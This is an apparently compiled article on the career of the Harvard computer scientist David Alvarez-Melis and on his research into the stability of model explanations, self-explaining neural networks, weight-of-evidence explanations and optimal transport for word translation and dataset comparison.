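# David Alvarez-Melis: career and research, from an MIT PhD to a Harvard professorship

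## Education, appointments, collaborators and honors

David Alvarez-Melis is an assistant professor of computer science at Harvard University, where he leads the Data-Centric Machine Learning (DCML) group. He is also associate faculty at Harvard's Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural and Artificial Intelligence. He studied mathematics in Mexico City and New York, earned a PhD in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2019, and then worked at Microsoft Research New England in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

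Three concepts recur in his research. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction that a separate method produces after training, such as a list of the words that contributed to a spam filter's classification. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution of mass onto another at the least total cost. The mass can be earth moved from heaps into holes, or the points of a dataset. With datasets, the minimum cost measures how different two of them are. Data-centric machine learning improves or explains models by studying and changing their data instead of their architecture.

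Alvarez-Melis set out two aims for this work in his Microsoft Research staff profile, *David Alvarez-Melis*. One is to make machine learning usable where data are scarce or the objective is ambiguous, which he approaches by aligning, comparing and optimizing datasets, largely with optimal transport. The other is to make models more trustworthy, partly by building explanations into them and making those explanations more like the ones people give each other. In *Data First*, a talk at the AstroAI workshop, Alvarez-Melis (2025) described a "fundamental shift" from model-centric to data-centric AI.

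### From Mexico City to MIT

Alvarez-Melis studied applied mathematics at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM) from 2006 to 2011. He lists Carlos Bosch Giral as his adviser and *The Lax-Milgram Theorem, Generalizations and Applications* as his thesis in a detailed CV from about late 2019. The theorem gives conditions under which certain equations have exactly one solution, and mathematicians use it mainly for partial differential equations. He graduated with highest honors in the top 1% of his class and was valedictorian.

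Alvarez-Melis first worked with data in the same years. His CV from about 2018 lists a job in 2009 and 2010 as a statistical analyst at LasQuinceLetras Solutions in Mexico City, where he applied statistical learning to large survey databases for market segmentation and brand research. During that time he was also Bosch's research assistant, working on the Lax-Milgram theorem and helping to compile a book of problems from Mexico's national mathematical olympiad.

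He moved to New York University's Courant Institute in 2011 for a master's degree in mathematics, which he completed in 2013 under Mehryar Mohri. His thesis, *The Matrix Multiplicative Weights Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, introduced him to domain adaptation, which he has worked on ever since. Domain adaptation means making a model trained on one kind of data perform well on another, such as getting a classifier trained on book reviews to judge reviews of kitchen appliances. On his homepage, Alvarez-Melis describes the thesis work as semidefinite programming, a form of optimization in which the unknown is a matrix that must satisfy a positivity condition. He also taught algebra and calculus at NYU as an adjunct instructor.

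Between his master's and his doctorate, he spent a year, 2013 to 2014, at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in New York State. He was a supplemental researcher in the speech recognition group, where Michael Picheny and Ken Church mentored him. One of his projects was to identify a speaker's gender from recordings when only some of them were labeled.

In 2014 he joined Tommi Jaakkola's laboratory at CSAIL, MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. He studied machine learning, with a minor in mathematical optimization. His early papers were mostly about language. He worked with Tatsunori Hashimoto and Jaakkola on word embeddings, which represent words as points in a space, and with Martin Saveski on finding topics in Twitter conversations. In 2017 he published his first work on explanation, a method for language models that turn one sequence into another. His first work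 on optimal transport appeared at a workshop that December, and he continued to work on both subjects.

In his doctoral thesis, *Optimal Transport in Structured Domains: Algorithms and Applications*, Alvarez Melis (2019) extended the classical theory of optimal transport to data with internal structure, such as trees and graphs. Jaakkola supervised the thesis, and the other two committee members were Stefanie Jegelka and Justin Solomon.

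He spent two of his MIT summers at Microsoft. From May to August 2016 he was in Redmond, Washington, where his mentors were Scott Yih, Ming-Wei Chang, Kristina Toutanova and Chris Meek. He worked on questions that a computer can answer only by chaining several facts from a database. From May to August 2018 he worked on robust, human-like interpretability at the New York laboratory, where his mentors were Hanna Wallach, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hal Daumé III. The second internship mattered more for his later work, because he and these three mentors published together on explanation in 2019 and 2021.

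### Microsoft Research and the move to Harvard

In January and February 2019, Alvarez-Melis gave the same talk, *Interpretation, Representation and Correspondence in Structured Domains*, at seven industrial laboratories, including DeepMind, Google, IBM and two Microsoft labs. According to his short résumé, he started as a postdoctoral researcher at one of these, Microsoft Research in Cambridge, in August 2019. He worked on optimal transport for meta-learning (learning from many tasks so that a new one needs fewer examples), the removal of bias, and adaptation. He later became a senior researcher in the lab's Machine Learning and Statistics group. The month of that promotion is unclear, but he held the title by October 2021, when Harvard announced that it had hired him.

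Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences (SEAS) announced in *Seven join Harvard computer science faculty* that Alvarez-Melis would become Assistant Professor of Computer Science and Applied Mathematics, but gave no start date for him. The student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson (2021), reported that the seven recruits would arrive between January 2022 and September 2023, with Sitan Chen and Jonathan Frankle arriving at the end of that period. A later, undated SEAS notice, *Harvard Engineering Welcomes Ten New Faculty*, grouped him with Chen and Frankle as joining "this academic year".

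On its first web page, his group, dotML, announced that it would officially launch in the summer of 2023. This is the best date for the start of his work at Harvard, although his formal appointment could have begun somewhat earlier. Harvard hired him in computer science and applied mathematics, but since at least June 2024 its pages have called him Assistant Professor of Computer Science.

dotML stood for Data-Oriented & Trustworthy Machine Learning, and its page carried a first greeting in April 2022, more than a year before the planned launch. The lab had its present name by July 2024, when an advertisement in circulation, Harvard University's *Postdoctoral Fellow in Modular Deep Learning*, invited applications to the "Data-Centric Machine Learning lab". DCML's current page still describes its subject as data-centric and trustworthy machine learning, and nothing suggests that the program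 changed with the name.

Alvarez-Melis gained a second Harvard post within about a year. On June 27, 2024, the Kempner Institute (2024) announced that he and the bioengineer Patrick Slade would become associate faculty on July 1 for three-year terms, joining eight others. The institute studies the basis of intelligence in brains and machines. Associate faculty collaborate with its other researchers, develop its programming and help set its scientific direction. Alvarez-Melis holds the role in addition to his professorship, and his term ends in mid-2027 unless the institute renews it.

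His main posts appear not to have changed during 2026. In September 2026 the Kempner Institute's profile page, *David Alvarez-Melis*, still listed him as assistant professor and associate faculty, with affiliations to the Harvard Data Science Initiative, the Center for Research on Computation and Society (CRCS) and Microsoft Research New England. In June 2026 CRCS's page, also titled *David Alvarez-Melis*, listed him as a member of the center's executive committee. In January 2026 he still described himself on his homepage as a researcher at Microsoft.

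At Harvard he teaches machine learning and optimal transport. His graduate course, *CS 2840 — Optimal Transport for Machine Learning* (Alvarez-Melis, 2025), starts with the founding formulations of Gaspard Monge and Leonid Kantorovich, then covers fast approximate algorithms and uses in generative modeling and domain adaptation. Guests led seven of the 19 sessions in fall 2025. They included Marco Cuturi, Rémi Flamary and Nicolas Courty, all well known in the field, and his co-author Youssef Mroueh.

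### Collaborators

At MIT he usually published with one or two other people, nearly always including Jaakkola. At Microsoft he wrote about explanation with his former internship mentors, and about datasets with Nicolò Fusi, his only co-author on the two main papers of 2020 and 2021. Some of his Harvard papers have many more authors. *Mixture of Parrots*, a 2025 study of how a type of language model memorizes and reasons, has ten. Harvard hired one of them, Sham Kakade, in the same round as Alvarez-Melis.

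The table lists each collaborator under the period when the collaboration began. It draws on the publication list on Alvarez-Melis's homepage and, for two 2025 papers, on his entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography.

| Period | Collaborator | Connection and joint work |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, 2014–2019 | Tommi Jaakkola | PhD adviser; word embeddings, explanation and optimal transport, 2015–2020 |
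| | Stefanie Jegelka | Member of the thesis committee; optimal transport, 2018–2023 |
| | Charlotte Bunne | Master's student at MIT and ETH Zurich whom he co-supervised in 2018; generative models, 2019 |
| | Guang-He Lee | Co-author, with Jaakkola, on networks that are easier to interpret, 2018–2019 |
| | Youssef Mroueh | Optimal transport for matching hierarchies and for optimizing over distributions, 2019–2022 |
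| Microsoft, 2018–2023 | Hanna Wallach, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, Hal Daumé III | Mentors of the 2018 internship; explanations modeled on human ones, 2019 and 2021 |
| | Nicolò Fusi | Comparing and transforming datasets, 2020–2021; language models, 2024–2025 |
| Harvard, since 2023 | Sham Kakade, Eran Malach, Samy Jelassi | Memorization and reasoning in language models, 2025 |
| | Tian Qin | First author of a paper on compressing training sets, 2024 |
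| | Naomi Saphra, Rosie Zhao | Abilities that emerge as language models grow, 2025 |
| | Jonathan Geuter | First author of a paper on networks that take whole distributions as input, 2025 |

Several of these partnerships continued after the period in which they began. Jegelka was a co-author again in 2023, four years after the thesis, and Fusi in 2025, after Alvarez-Melis had left for Harvard. Saphra, a Harvard colleague, ended her fellowship at the Kempner Institute on June 30, 2026 to become an assistant professor at Boston University (John, 2026, *Kempner Institute Celebrates Research Fellows Naomi Saphra and Alex Damian*).

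### Honors and service

The honors in his CVs are early Mexican awards for his undergraduate thesis and for study abroad, and several others from 2018, near the end of his doctorate.

- **2006–2009:** Academic Excellence Scholarship from ITAM, for his undergraduate studies.
- **2011:** second place in the Sotero Prieto Prize, which the Mexican Mathematical Society gives each year for the best undergraduate mathematics theses in the country.
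- **2011–2013 and 2014–2018:** fellowships for graduate study abroad from CONACYT, Mexico's Council of Science and Technology. They cover the master's degree and most of the PhD.
- **2012:** second place in ITAM's Alumni Research Prize, in the category for undergraduate theses.
- **2012–2013:** an award for graduate study abroad from the Mexican Ministry of Education.
- **2018:** Hewlett Packard Graduate Fellowship, which supported one term of the PhD.
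- **2018:** Key Scientific Challenges award from AI2, the Allen Institute for AI, with $10,000 in unrestricted research money.
- **2018:** finalist for the Facebook Fellowship, one of 30 from about 800 applicants.
- **2018:** best paper award at a workshop on relational representation learning at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Bunne was the first author, and Jegelka and Andreas Krause were the other co-authors. The paper was an early version of their 2019 work on generative models.

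The 2018 awards differ in importance. The workshop prize drew on a small, specialized pool of papers, and he was a finalist for the fellowship, not a recipient. His profiles at Harvard, the Kempner Institute and Microsoft list no prizes since 2019, only appointments.

In 2018 he helped organize RIIAA, a student-run artificial intelligence conference in Mexico City, and gave a talk there on word embeddings and neural networks. At MIT he served on the graduate admissions committee of the electrical engineering and computer science department in 2017 and 2019, and he co-chaired orientation for the Graduate Student Council. He also reviewed papers for most of the main conferences in machine learning and language processing. He received an outstanding reviewer award from ACL-IJCNLP, a language-processing conference, in 2015, and reviewer awards from NeurIPS in 2018 and 2019, both of which included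 free registration.

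## Work on explaining model predictions

### Measuring whether explanations are stable

A post-hoc explanation is hard to trust if a very small change in the input changes it substantially. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed a way to measure this weakness and applied it to seven popular methods. They gave two reasons for wanting explanations to be stable, meaning that nearly identical inputs receive nearly identical explanations. First, an explanation that is valid around a given point should stay roughly constant near that point. Second, a stable explanation can be used in place of the complex model to predict its behavior near that point.

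Their measure treats an explanation method as a function f that turns an input x into a list of scores, usually one per feature. For each x, they searched for the nearby input x′ that changes the explanation most in proportion to the change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a small distance ε of x

This is called a local Lipschitz estimate, after the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. Suppose a model has two features, and moving an input by 0.1 changes the explanation from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.7). Each score has changed by 0.5, so the explanation has moved √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. Dividing by 0.1 gives a ratio of about 7.1, and the two features have swapped places in importance. No single value counts as good, so the authors used the ratio only to compare methods.

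Three of the seven methods change the input and observe how the output changes. LIME fits a simple model to the black box's behavior around one input, SHAP averages the effect of including or leaving out each feature, and occlusion covers up parts of the input. The other four (saliency maps, gradient × input, integrated gradients and layerwise relevance propagation) use a network's gradients or internal activations.

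Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested LIME and SHAP on random forests trained on standard tabular datasets. They also used COMPAS, a dataset of people with scores for their risk of reoffending. Its variables are categories, which can't be changed by small amounts, so they compared pairs of real cases instead. They ran all seven methods on a network that classifies MNIST's handwritten digits, and tested a few ImageNet photographs on a larger network.

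On MNIST, tiny changes to the image significantly affected every method's explanations, and LIME was the least stable. It is especially sensitive because it scores patches of pixels and gives most patches no weight. Methods that perturb the input were generally less stable than those that use gradients, but gradient-based methods could also be unstable. An almost invisible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff lowered the model's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different saliency map.

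The authors raised the objection that a shifting explanation might accurately describe a shifting model. Their example was an image classifier that relies partly on background noise, and on different noise in each picture. They answered that the right explanation depends on its purpose. Someone debugging the classifier needs to see the noisy pixels. To understand both the classifier and the object in the picture, a person needs the features that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

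Alvarez-Melis had already worked on using explanations to debug models. In 2017 he told MIT News, in *How neural networks think*, that one purpose of interpretability was "to improve systems, by understanding what they're getting wrong and why." He and Jaakkola had built a tool that fed variations of a sentence to a translator or chatbot to find which input words affected which output words. With it, they found that a translator had translated "dancer" in "The dancer is charming" as the feminine "danseuse" as much because of "charming" as because of "dancer". An explanation that left out the effect of "charming" would have hidden this fault.

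Later work has partly separated the instability caused by the model from that caused by the explanation method. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proved that a smooth model limits how fast SHAP's explanations can change. For example, with 16 features and straight-line distance, if the model's output changes at a rate of at most L, the explanations change at a rate of at most 8L. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) found a similar limit for a variant of LIME, which loosens as the model's gradients get steeper. These results give the objection some support, because less smooth models allow explanations to change faster.

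However, some of the instability in standard LIME's explanations comes from the method rather than the model. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) points out that LIME draws a new random set of neighboring points each time it runs, so two runs on the same input can disagree.

A stable method can still give incorrect explanations. One that gave every input the same scores would have a perfect ratio of zero. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared explanations with the known workings of simple models, and found that LIME was the least stable of three methods but the most accurate.

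### Building the explanation into the model

On his project page, *Bridging the gap between model expressiveness and transparency*, Alvarez-Melis describes his next step as a move "From Extrinsic to Intrinsic Explanations". In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), he and Jaakkola designed the self-explaining neural network (SENN), which computes each prediction from the same quantities that explain it.

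They started from linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so that anyone can read off what each feature contributed. They then loosened it in three steps:

1. The coefficients become relevance weights θ(x), which a neural network computes afresh for each input. This makes the model far more flexible, but without further limits it is no easier to interpret than any other deep network.
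2. A small set of concepts h(x) replaces the raw features. For images these might be strokes or shapes instead of pixels.
3. An aggregator g combines the products of weights and concepts. It must keep the contributions separate, and its output must never fall when one of them rises. In the experiments it was a plain sum.

The whole model is then:

f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x))

Suppose a network is scoring an image as a possible 7. It finds a diagonal stroke to degree 0.9, with a relevance of 2, and a closed loop to degree 0.1, with a relevance of −3. Multiplying each degree by its relevance gives contributions of 1.8 and −0.3, which add up to a score of 1.5. The explanation is the list of concepts and their relevance values, so no second model is needed to approximate the network.

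Training minimizes a loss with three parts:

L_y(f(x), y) + λL_θ(f) + ξL_h(x, x̂)

L_y penalizes wrong predictions. A decoder reconstructs the input from the concepts, and L_h grows with the difference between the original x and the reconstruction x̂. This penalizes concepts that lose information, while a sparsity constraint favors using few concepts for each input. The settings λ and ξ control the weights of the added terms.

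L_θ is the gradient penalty, which keeps the weights stable:

L_θ(f) = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₓʰ(x)‖

Here ∇ₓf(x) is the rate at which the prediction changes with the input, and Jₓʰ(x) is a table of the rates at which the concepts change. The penalty measures the difference between the two terms, which would be zero if the weights were constants, as in linear regression. With a single feature and h(x) = x, the model is f(x) = θ(x)x, its slope is θ(x) + xθ′(x), and the penalty is |xθ′(x)|, which grows with the speed at which the weight changes. The model should act almost like a linear model around any one input, though it can behave very differently in distant regions.

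This reduced accuracy only slightly. On MNIST the network scored 99.11% with no gradient penalty and 98.7% with the strongest one tested. On COMPAS it scored 82.02%, against 78.54% for logistic regression. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, it scored 78.56%, which the authors considered normal for a network of its size. A moderate penalty sometimes improved accuracy.

SENN was also much more stable than the post-hoc methods on every dataset in the comparison. One example from the COMPAS data compared two people who differed only in whether they were recorded as African American. The network trained with the penalty gave more consistent explanations of its predictions for the two than the network trained without it.

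### Are the learned concepts understandable?

The stability test for SENN could not detect unstable learned concepts, because it divided the change in the weights by the change in the concepts, h(x), rather than by the change in the input. A sudden jump in h(x) therefore made the ratio smaller. On tabular data this made no difference, because the concepts were the input features.

In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) tested this point using code that Alvarez-Melis had shared with them. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST and searched for small changes to an image that would alter its concepts but not its predicted label. In one case the network still classified a 9 as a 9, but its concepts came to resemble those of a 2. The weights θ(x) barely changed. Across the test set, an altered image was typically closer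 in concept space to an image of a different digit than an unaltered image was to its nearest match of the same digit.

This is a serious problem for SENN because the concepts are half of its explanation. Zheng and colleagues suggested training the concept encoder on such altered images or adding a separate stability requirement for h(x). The original paper described learning interpretable concepts as "a challenging task in its own right" and left other ways of making them understandable to future work.

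Other researchers examined whether the concepts match ones that people use. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) studied a SENN trained on MNIST with five concepts. It matched three of them to vertical lines, horizontal lines and loops, but the other two fitted none of the human concepts tested. That is a fair result for handwritten digits, which are very simple images.

*C-SENN* (2022) reported that SENN's concepts become less interpretable in settings like driving scenes, and improved them with contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell similar examples from dissimilar ones. *Q-SENN* (2023) criticized the original for lacking accuracy and not extending to complex datasets beyond MNIST. The CIFAR-10 result partly counters this criticism, but CIFAR-10 is itself a small benchmark.

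Both papers kept the basic design and tried to repair it. The wider approach has also grown. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) sorts such models into five families, one of which uses concepts to explain predictions.

### Weight of evidence

An explanation can have the mathematical properties of stability and faithfulness and still be useless to the person reading it. Alvarez-Melis drew on the social sciences to bring explanations "closer to the way humans explain", an aim given in his Microsoft profile. He pursued this with his former internship mentors, first in a workshop paper, *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019). The full version, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021), appeared at HCOMP, a conference on human computation.

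Alvarez-Melis and his colleagues drew five principles from research on how people explain things. An explanation should say why the model chose one answer over another, and it should account for every alternative. It should come in simple pieces, use quantities that are easy to understand, and include only the most relevant facts. Most existing methods broke several of these principles because they gave one list of scores for the predicted answer and left out the alternatives.

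Their method uses the weight of evidence, an old idea that the statistician I. J. Good popularized. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, it is:

woe(h : e) = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

If a fever is twice as likely in people with the flu as in people without it, the weight of evidence a fever provides for flu is log 2. A negative value counts against the hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, adding the weight of evidence to the prior log odds gives the log odds after seeing the evidence. Suppose 10% of patients have the flu, which is odds of 1 to 9. A fever doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or a probability of about 18%, so flu is still unlikely even though the evidence favors it. Keeping the weight of evidence separate from the odds is useful because people, including experts, often neglect the base rate.

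When there are many possible answers, the method rules them out in stages. It might first show why a model predicted a viral disease rather than a bacterial one, and then why it predicted flu rather than another virus. It can also group features, such as related symptoms.

The main difficulty is that the formula requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, which most models do not compute. For a black-box model, the researchers estimated these probabilities by fitting a separate model to its predictions. They acknowledged that the method is limited because these estimates are hard to make well for complex data such as images.

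They repeated the 2018 stability test with a slightly different standard. A very high ratio still counted against a method, but so did a ratio near zero, since an explanation should respond to real changes. Weight of evidence did at least as well as LIME and SHAP on all but one dataset. The conditions favored it, because the classifier was Gaussian naive Bayes, which already works with the probabilities that weight of evidence needs.

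The user study involved ten machine learning practitioners. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, they used the tool to answer questions about a model that sorted news articles into six categories. Seven struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, and most ignored them or used them incorrectly. They could still answer questions in the main task for which those probabilities mattered. Seven participants also used the staged explanations to answer accurately why the model had ruled out certain categories. One participant compared these explanations to a "story of how the prediction was made."

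Two participants gave wrong answers after confusing negative evidence with negative feature values, and not everyone expected to use the tool in their own work. The study shows that practitioners can use these explanations, but it had only ten participants and tested no other tool, so it does not show that the explanations are better than LIME's or SHAP's.

### Predicting behavior on unseen data

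At Harvard, Alvarez-Melis returned to the idea that a good explanation should predict what a model will do, this time on data very different from what it has seen. For *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), he and his co-authors trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires them to nest properly. Both accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the first accepts "())(". The researchers kept all strings on which the rules disagree out of training.

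All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data, but they handled the unfamiliar strings differently, with most following one rule or the other. The researchers then asked whether they could tell which rule a model had learned from its behavior on familiar strings alone.

They examined attention heads, the components that determine how much weight a Transformer gives to each part of its input. In some models, certain heads tracked the places where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones, which breaks proper nesting. Models with such heads were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings. The pattern held separately among two-layer and three-layer models, so size alone did not explain it. A similar pattern appeared in 79 models that learned to turn English statements into questions.

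Li and colleagues disabled the patterns by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Performance on the nesting rule got worse, as expected, in models with one type of tracking head, but unexpectedly improved in models with a more common type. The more common heads were a sign that the model had learned the nesting rule, yet they were interfering with it. Disabling the heads made almost no difference in the question-forming models.

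This differs from the idea behind SENN, that an explanation can be trusted because the model computes its prediction from it. A feature can reliably indicate a behavior without helping to produce it, just as a symptom can indicate a disease without causing it. The study also found that disabling attention reduced accuracy on familiar data by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on unfamiliar data. A component that seems unimportant in ordinary tests may therefore matter a great deal on other data.

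The researchers presented their result as a proof of concept. They had hundreds of small models and knew in advance which rules to look for, while someone studying a single large language model has neither advantage. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) pursues the same goal, arguing that interpretations should yield predictions that help researchers find a model's failures before ordinary tests do.

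### The 2026 case against post-hoc explanation

In February 2026, Alvarez-Melis joined 48 co-authors in a much broader critique. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026) argues that the effort to explain black-box models to their users has largely failed and that researchers should change course. The paper does not identify which arguments are his.

The group objects on practical grounds that explanations often make people trust a system without helping them notice when it is wrong. It cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI model, shown with explanations, lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The drop is not evidence that the explanations caused harm, since the model itself was biased, but they did not help the clinicians recognize the bias.

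The paper also makes a logical argument against post-hoc methods, which typically explain a complex model with a simpler one. If the simpler model matched the original completely, the original would not be a black box and would need no such explanation. If it does not match, users need something else to tell them where the simpler model goes wrong, then something to explain that, and so on. This argument seems too strong. An approximate explanation can be useful without a second explanation of its errors, provided that users know roughly how far to trust it, and tests like the 2018 stability measure can help them find out.

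Afroogh and colleagues want experts in each field to test and certify what AI systems produce, rather than relying on explanations for end users. They compare this to acetaminophen, which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. They also call for firmer scientific standards for knowledge that comes from AI, systems suited to particular groups of users, and continued study by developers of models' inner workings, which would include the study of attention heads.

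The critique explicitly excludes models that are interpretable by design, so it does not apply to SENN. It is relevant to some of Alvarez-Melis's other work, because when the weight-of-evidence method is used to explain a black box, it relies on a separate model fitted to the black box's predictions, the kind of approach the group distrusts.

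## Optimal transport, from word translation to comparing datasets

### The transport problem

Alvarez-Melis's second line of work builds on optimal transport, a problem that Gaspard Monge posed in the 18th century. In the discrete version, each source point i, or heap, holds an amount of mass aᵢ and each target point j, or hole, needs an amount bⱼ. A cost matrix C lists the cost Cᵢⱼ of moving one unit from i to j. A coupling Γ is a table of the amounts moved. Its rows must add up to the source amounts and its columns to the target amounts, so that every heap empties and every hole fills exactly. The task is to find the coupling with the lowest total cost:

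OT(a, b) = min Σᵢⱼ Γᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ, over all Γ ≥ 0 with row sums a and column sums b

Suppose heaps at positions 0 and 4 each contain half the earth, holes at 1 and 6 can each hold half, and the cost is the amount of earth times the distance it moves. Moving earth from 0 to 1 and from 4 to 6 costs 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. The opposite pairing costs 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5. The lowest possible cost, 1.5, is the Wasserstein distance between the two arrangements.

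Monge required each heap to go to a single hole, which is impossible with one heap and two holes to fill. In 1942, Leonid Kantorovich allowed heaps to be split. A coupling can therefore also serve as a soft matching between two sets of objects, such as words or images.

Exact methods take time proportional to about n³ log n for n points, so doubling the number of points makes them more than eight times slower. Researchers often solve a slightly different problem that favors couplings that spread the mass out. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this version quickly by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a table until their sums match the two distributions. Marco Cuturi popularized this approach in machine learning in 2013.

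### Adding structure

In his thesis, Alvarez Melis argued that these faster algorithms had greatly eased the problem of speed, and that the main limitation left was classic transport's failure to account for structure in the data. It evaluates each move separately, so it cannot favor moving related points together. It also assumes that distances between points in the two sets are meaningful, which is false if one set has been rotated in an unknown way. The thesis offers methods that account for groups, unknown transformations and trees.

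For groups, he used submodular costs, where each further move between the same two groups adds less to the total. One formula in *Structured Optimal Transport* (2017), written with Jaakkola and Jegelka, leaves the cost between two groups unchanged up to a threshold and replaces any excess with its square root. With a threshold of 1, moves from one group with a total cost of 5 count as 1 + √4 = 3 if they all go to the same target group, and as 2 × (1 + √1.5), or about 4.4, if they are split evenly between two. As a result, images of the same digit, for example, tend to stay together when a coupling moves them to a new dataset.

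*Towards Optimal Transport with Global Invariances* (2018) handles unknown transformations with an algorithm that starts from a random transformation, finds the best coupling, then finds the transformation that best fits that coupling, and repeats both steps.

Trees and other hierarchies fit well in hyperbolic space, where the room for branches grows with distance from the center. However, two representations of the same tree can have their branches in different places, and no rotation will line them up. *Unsupervised Hierarchy Matching with Optimal Transport over Hyperbolic Spaces* (2019) reports that methods designed for ordinary space performed very poorly on such data, even after adjustment. Its method trains a neural network to reshape one space to fit the other while minimizing the transport cost.

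### Matching words without a dictionary

The thesis also includes a way to handle rotations without estimating them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) used it in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* to translate words using only separate word embeddings for each language, without a dictionary or parallel texts.

An embedding algorithm places words with related meanings near each other, but the orientation of the whole space is arbitrary, so the distance from the English vector for "cat" to the Spanish vector for "gato" is meaningless. Distances within a language, such as from "cat" to "dog", are still meaningful because rotating the space does not change them. If words relate to each other in similar ways in both languages, these distances are enough to match words between the two.

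Suppose "cat" and "dog" are 1 apart, "cat" and "car" are 4 apart, and "dog" and "car" are 4.5 apart. If the Spanish words have the same three distances, only one matching between the English and Spanish words preserves them all, because the three distances all differ. If they were all equal, every matching would fit equally well.

The Gromov-Wasserstein distance turns this idea into an objective. Here C and C′ hold the distances within each language, and Γ is again a coupling:

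GW = min Σᵢⱼₖₗ ½(Cᵢₖ − C′ⱼₗ)² Γᵢⱼ Γₖₗ

Each term compares a pair of English words, i and k, with a pair of Spanish words, j and l. Matching "cat" with "gato" and "dog" with "perro" adds no penalty, because the distance between the two words is 1 in both languages. Matching "dog" with "coche" (car) instead compares a distance of 1 with a distance of 4, which adds a penalty of ½ × 3² = 4.5.

This is harder than ordinary transport because the penalty for one match depends on the others, and an algorithm can settle on a solution that isn't the best overall. The researchers used an existing method that solves a series of ordinary transport problems, updating the penalties after each one. With 20,000 words per language, the formula has 1.6 × 10¹⁷ combinations, but an algebraic shortcut reduces the work in each round about ten thousandfold. The researchers matched as many words as the computer's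 memory allowed, found the rotation that best fitted those matches, and used it to translate the rest of the vocabulary.

The table shows the percentage of top-ranked translations that were correct. The main competing method, from Conneau and colleagues, also needed no dictionary. It used adversarial training, in which one network learns to map words between languages while another is trained to distinguish the mapped words from real ones. The last column shows results for a simpler method that learned from 5,000 known translations.

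| Direction | Gromov-Wasserstein | Adversarial rival | With 5,000 known translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 81.7 | 81.7 | 81.2 |
| English to French | 81.3 | 82.3 | 81.2 |
| English to German | 71.9 | 74.0 | 73.6 |
| English to Italian | 78.9 | 77.4 | 76.3 |
| English to Russian | 45.1 | 52.4 | 51.7 |
| Russian to English | 43.7 | 61.4 | 63.7 |
| Average minutes per language pair | 37 | 957 | 3 |

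Gromov-Wasserstein was about 26 times faster than the adversarial method on the same computer. It was similarly accurate for the western European languages but much less accurate for Russian. Decreases in its objective during training closely matched increases in translation accuracy, so a user without a dictionary could still tell whether the method was making progress.

These embeddings came from Wikipedia, whose editions cover similar subjects. On a harder dataset with less comparable texts, the distances in the two languages had different ranges, and the researchers had to rescale them. Accuracy was then 49.2% for English to Italian, against 48.5% for the best competing method, but only 18.3% for English to Finnish, against 33.5%. The method works best when the two languages' embeddings have similar internal geometry, which is less likely for distant languages or mismatched texts.

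### A distance between labeled datasets

At Microsoft, Alvarez-Melis used optimal transport to compare whole datasets. A developer with few labeled examples often pretrains a model on a larger dataset and then fine-tunes it on the small one, so it helps to know which large dataset is closest to the small one. Labels from different datasets can be hard to compare. Microsoft's *Measuring dataset similarity using optimal transport* gives the example of "shoe" in FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and "6" in MNIST. Ignoring labels is risky because two datasets can contain nearly identical images but sort them into completely different classes.

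The solution of Alvarez-Melis and Fusi, in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (2020), was to represent each label by the distribution of its examples. "Shoe" becomes the collection of shoe images and "6" the collection of sixes, and the Wasserstein distance can compare the two. The ground distance between two labeled examples combines the distance between their inputs with the distance between their labels:

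d((x, y), (x′, y′)) = √(‖x − x′‖² + W₂(α_y, α_y′)²)

Here α_y is the distribution of inputs with label y, and W₂ is the Wasserstein distance based on squared costs. For example, two one-dimensional inputs might be 0 and 4, with their labels represented by Gaussians (bell curves) with variance 1 and means 0 and 3. The curves have the same shape, so the W₂ distance between them is the difference between their means, 3. The ground distance is then √(4² + 3²) = √(16 + 9) = 5. If the second curve had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the difference in width would add 2² = 4 under the root, giving √29, or about 5.4.

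These ground distances, squared, form the cost matrix of an ordinary transport problem, whose solution gives the dataset distance. The method requires no model training and works even when the datasets have no labels in common.

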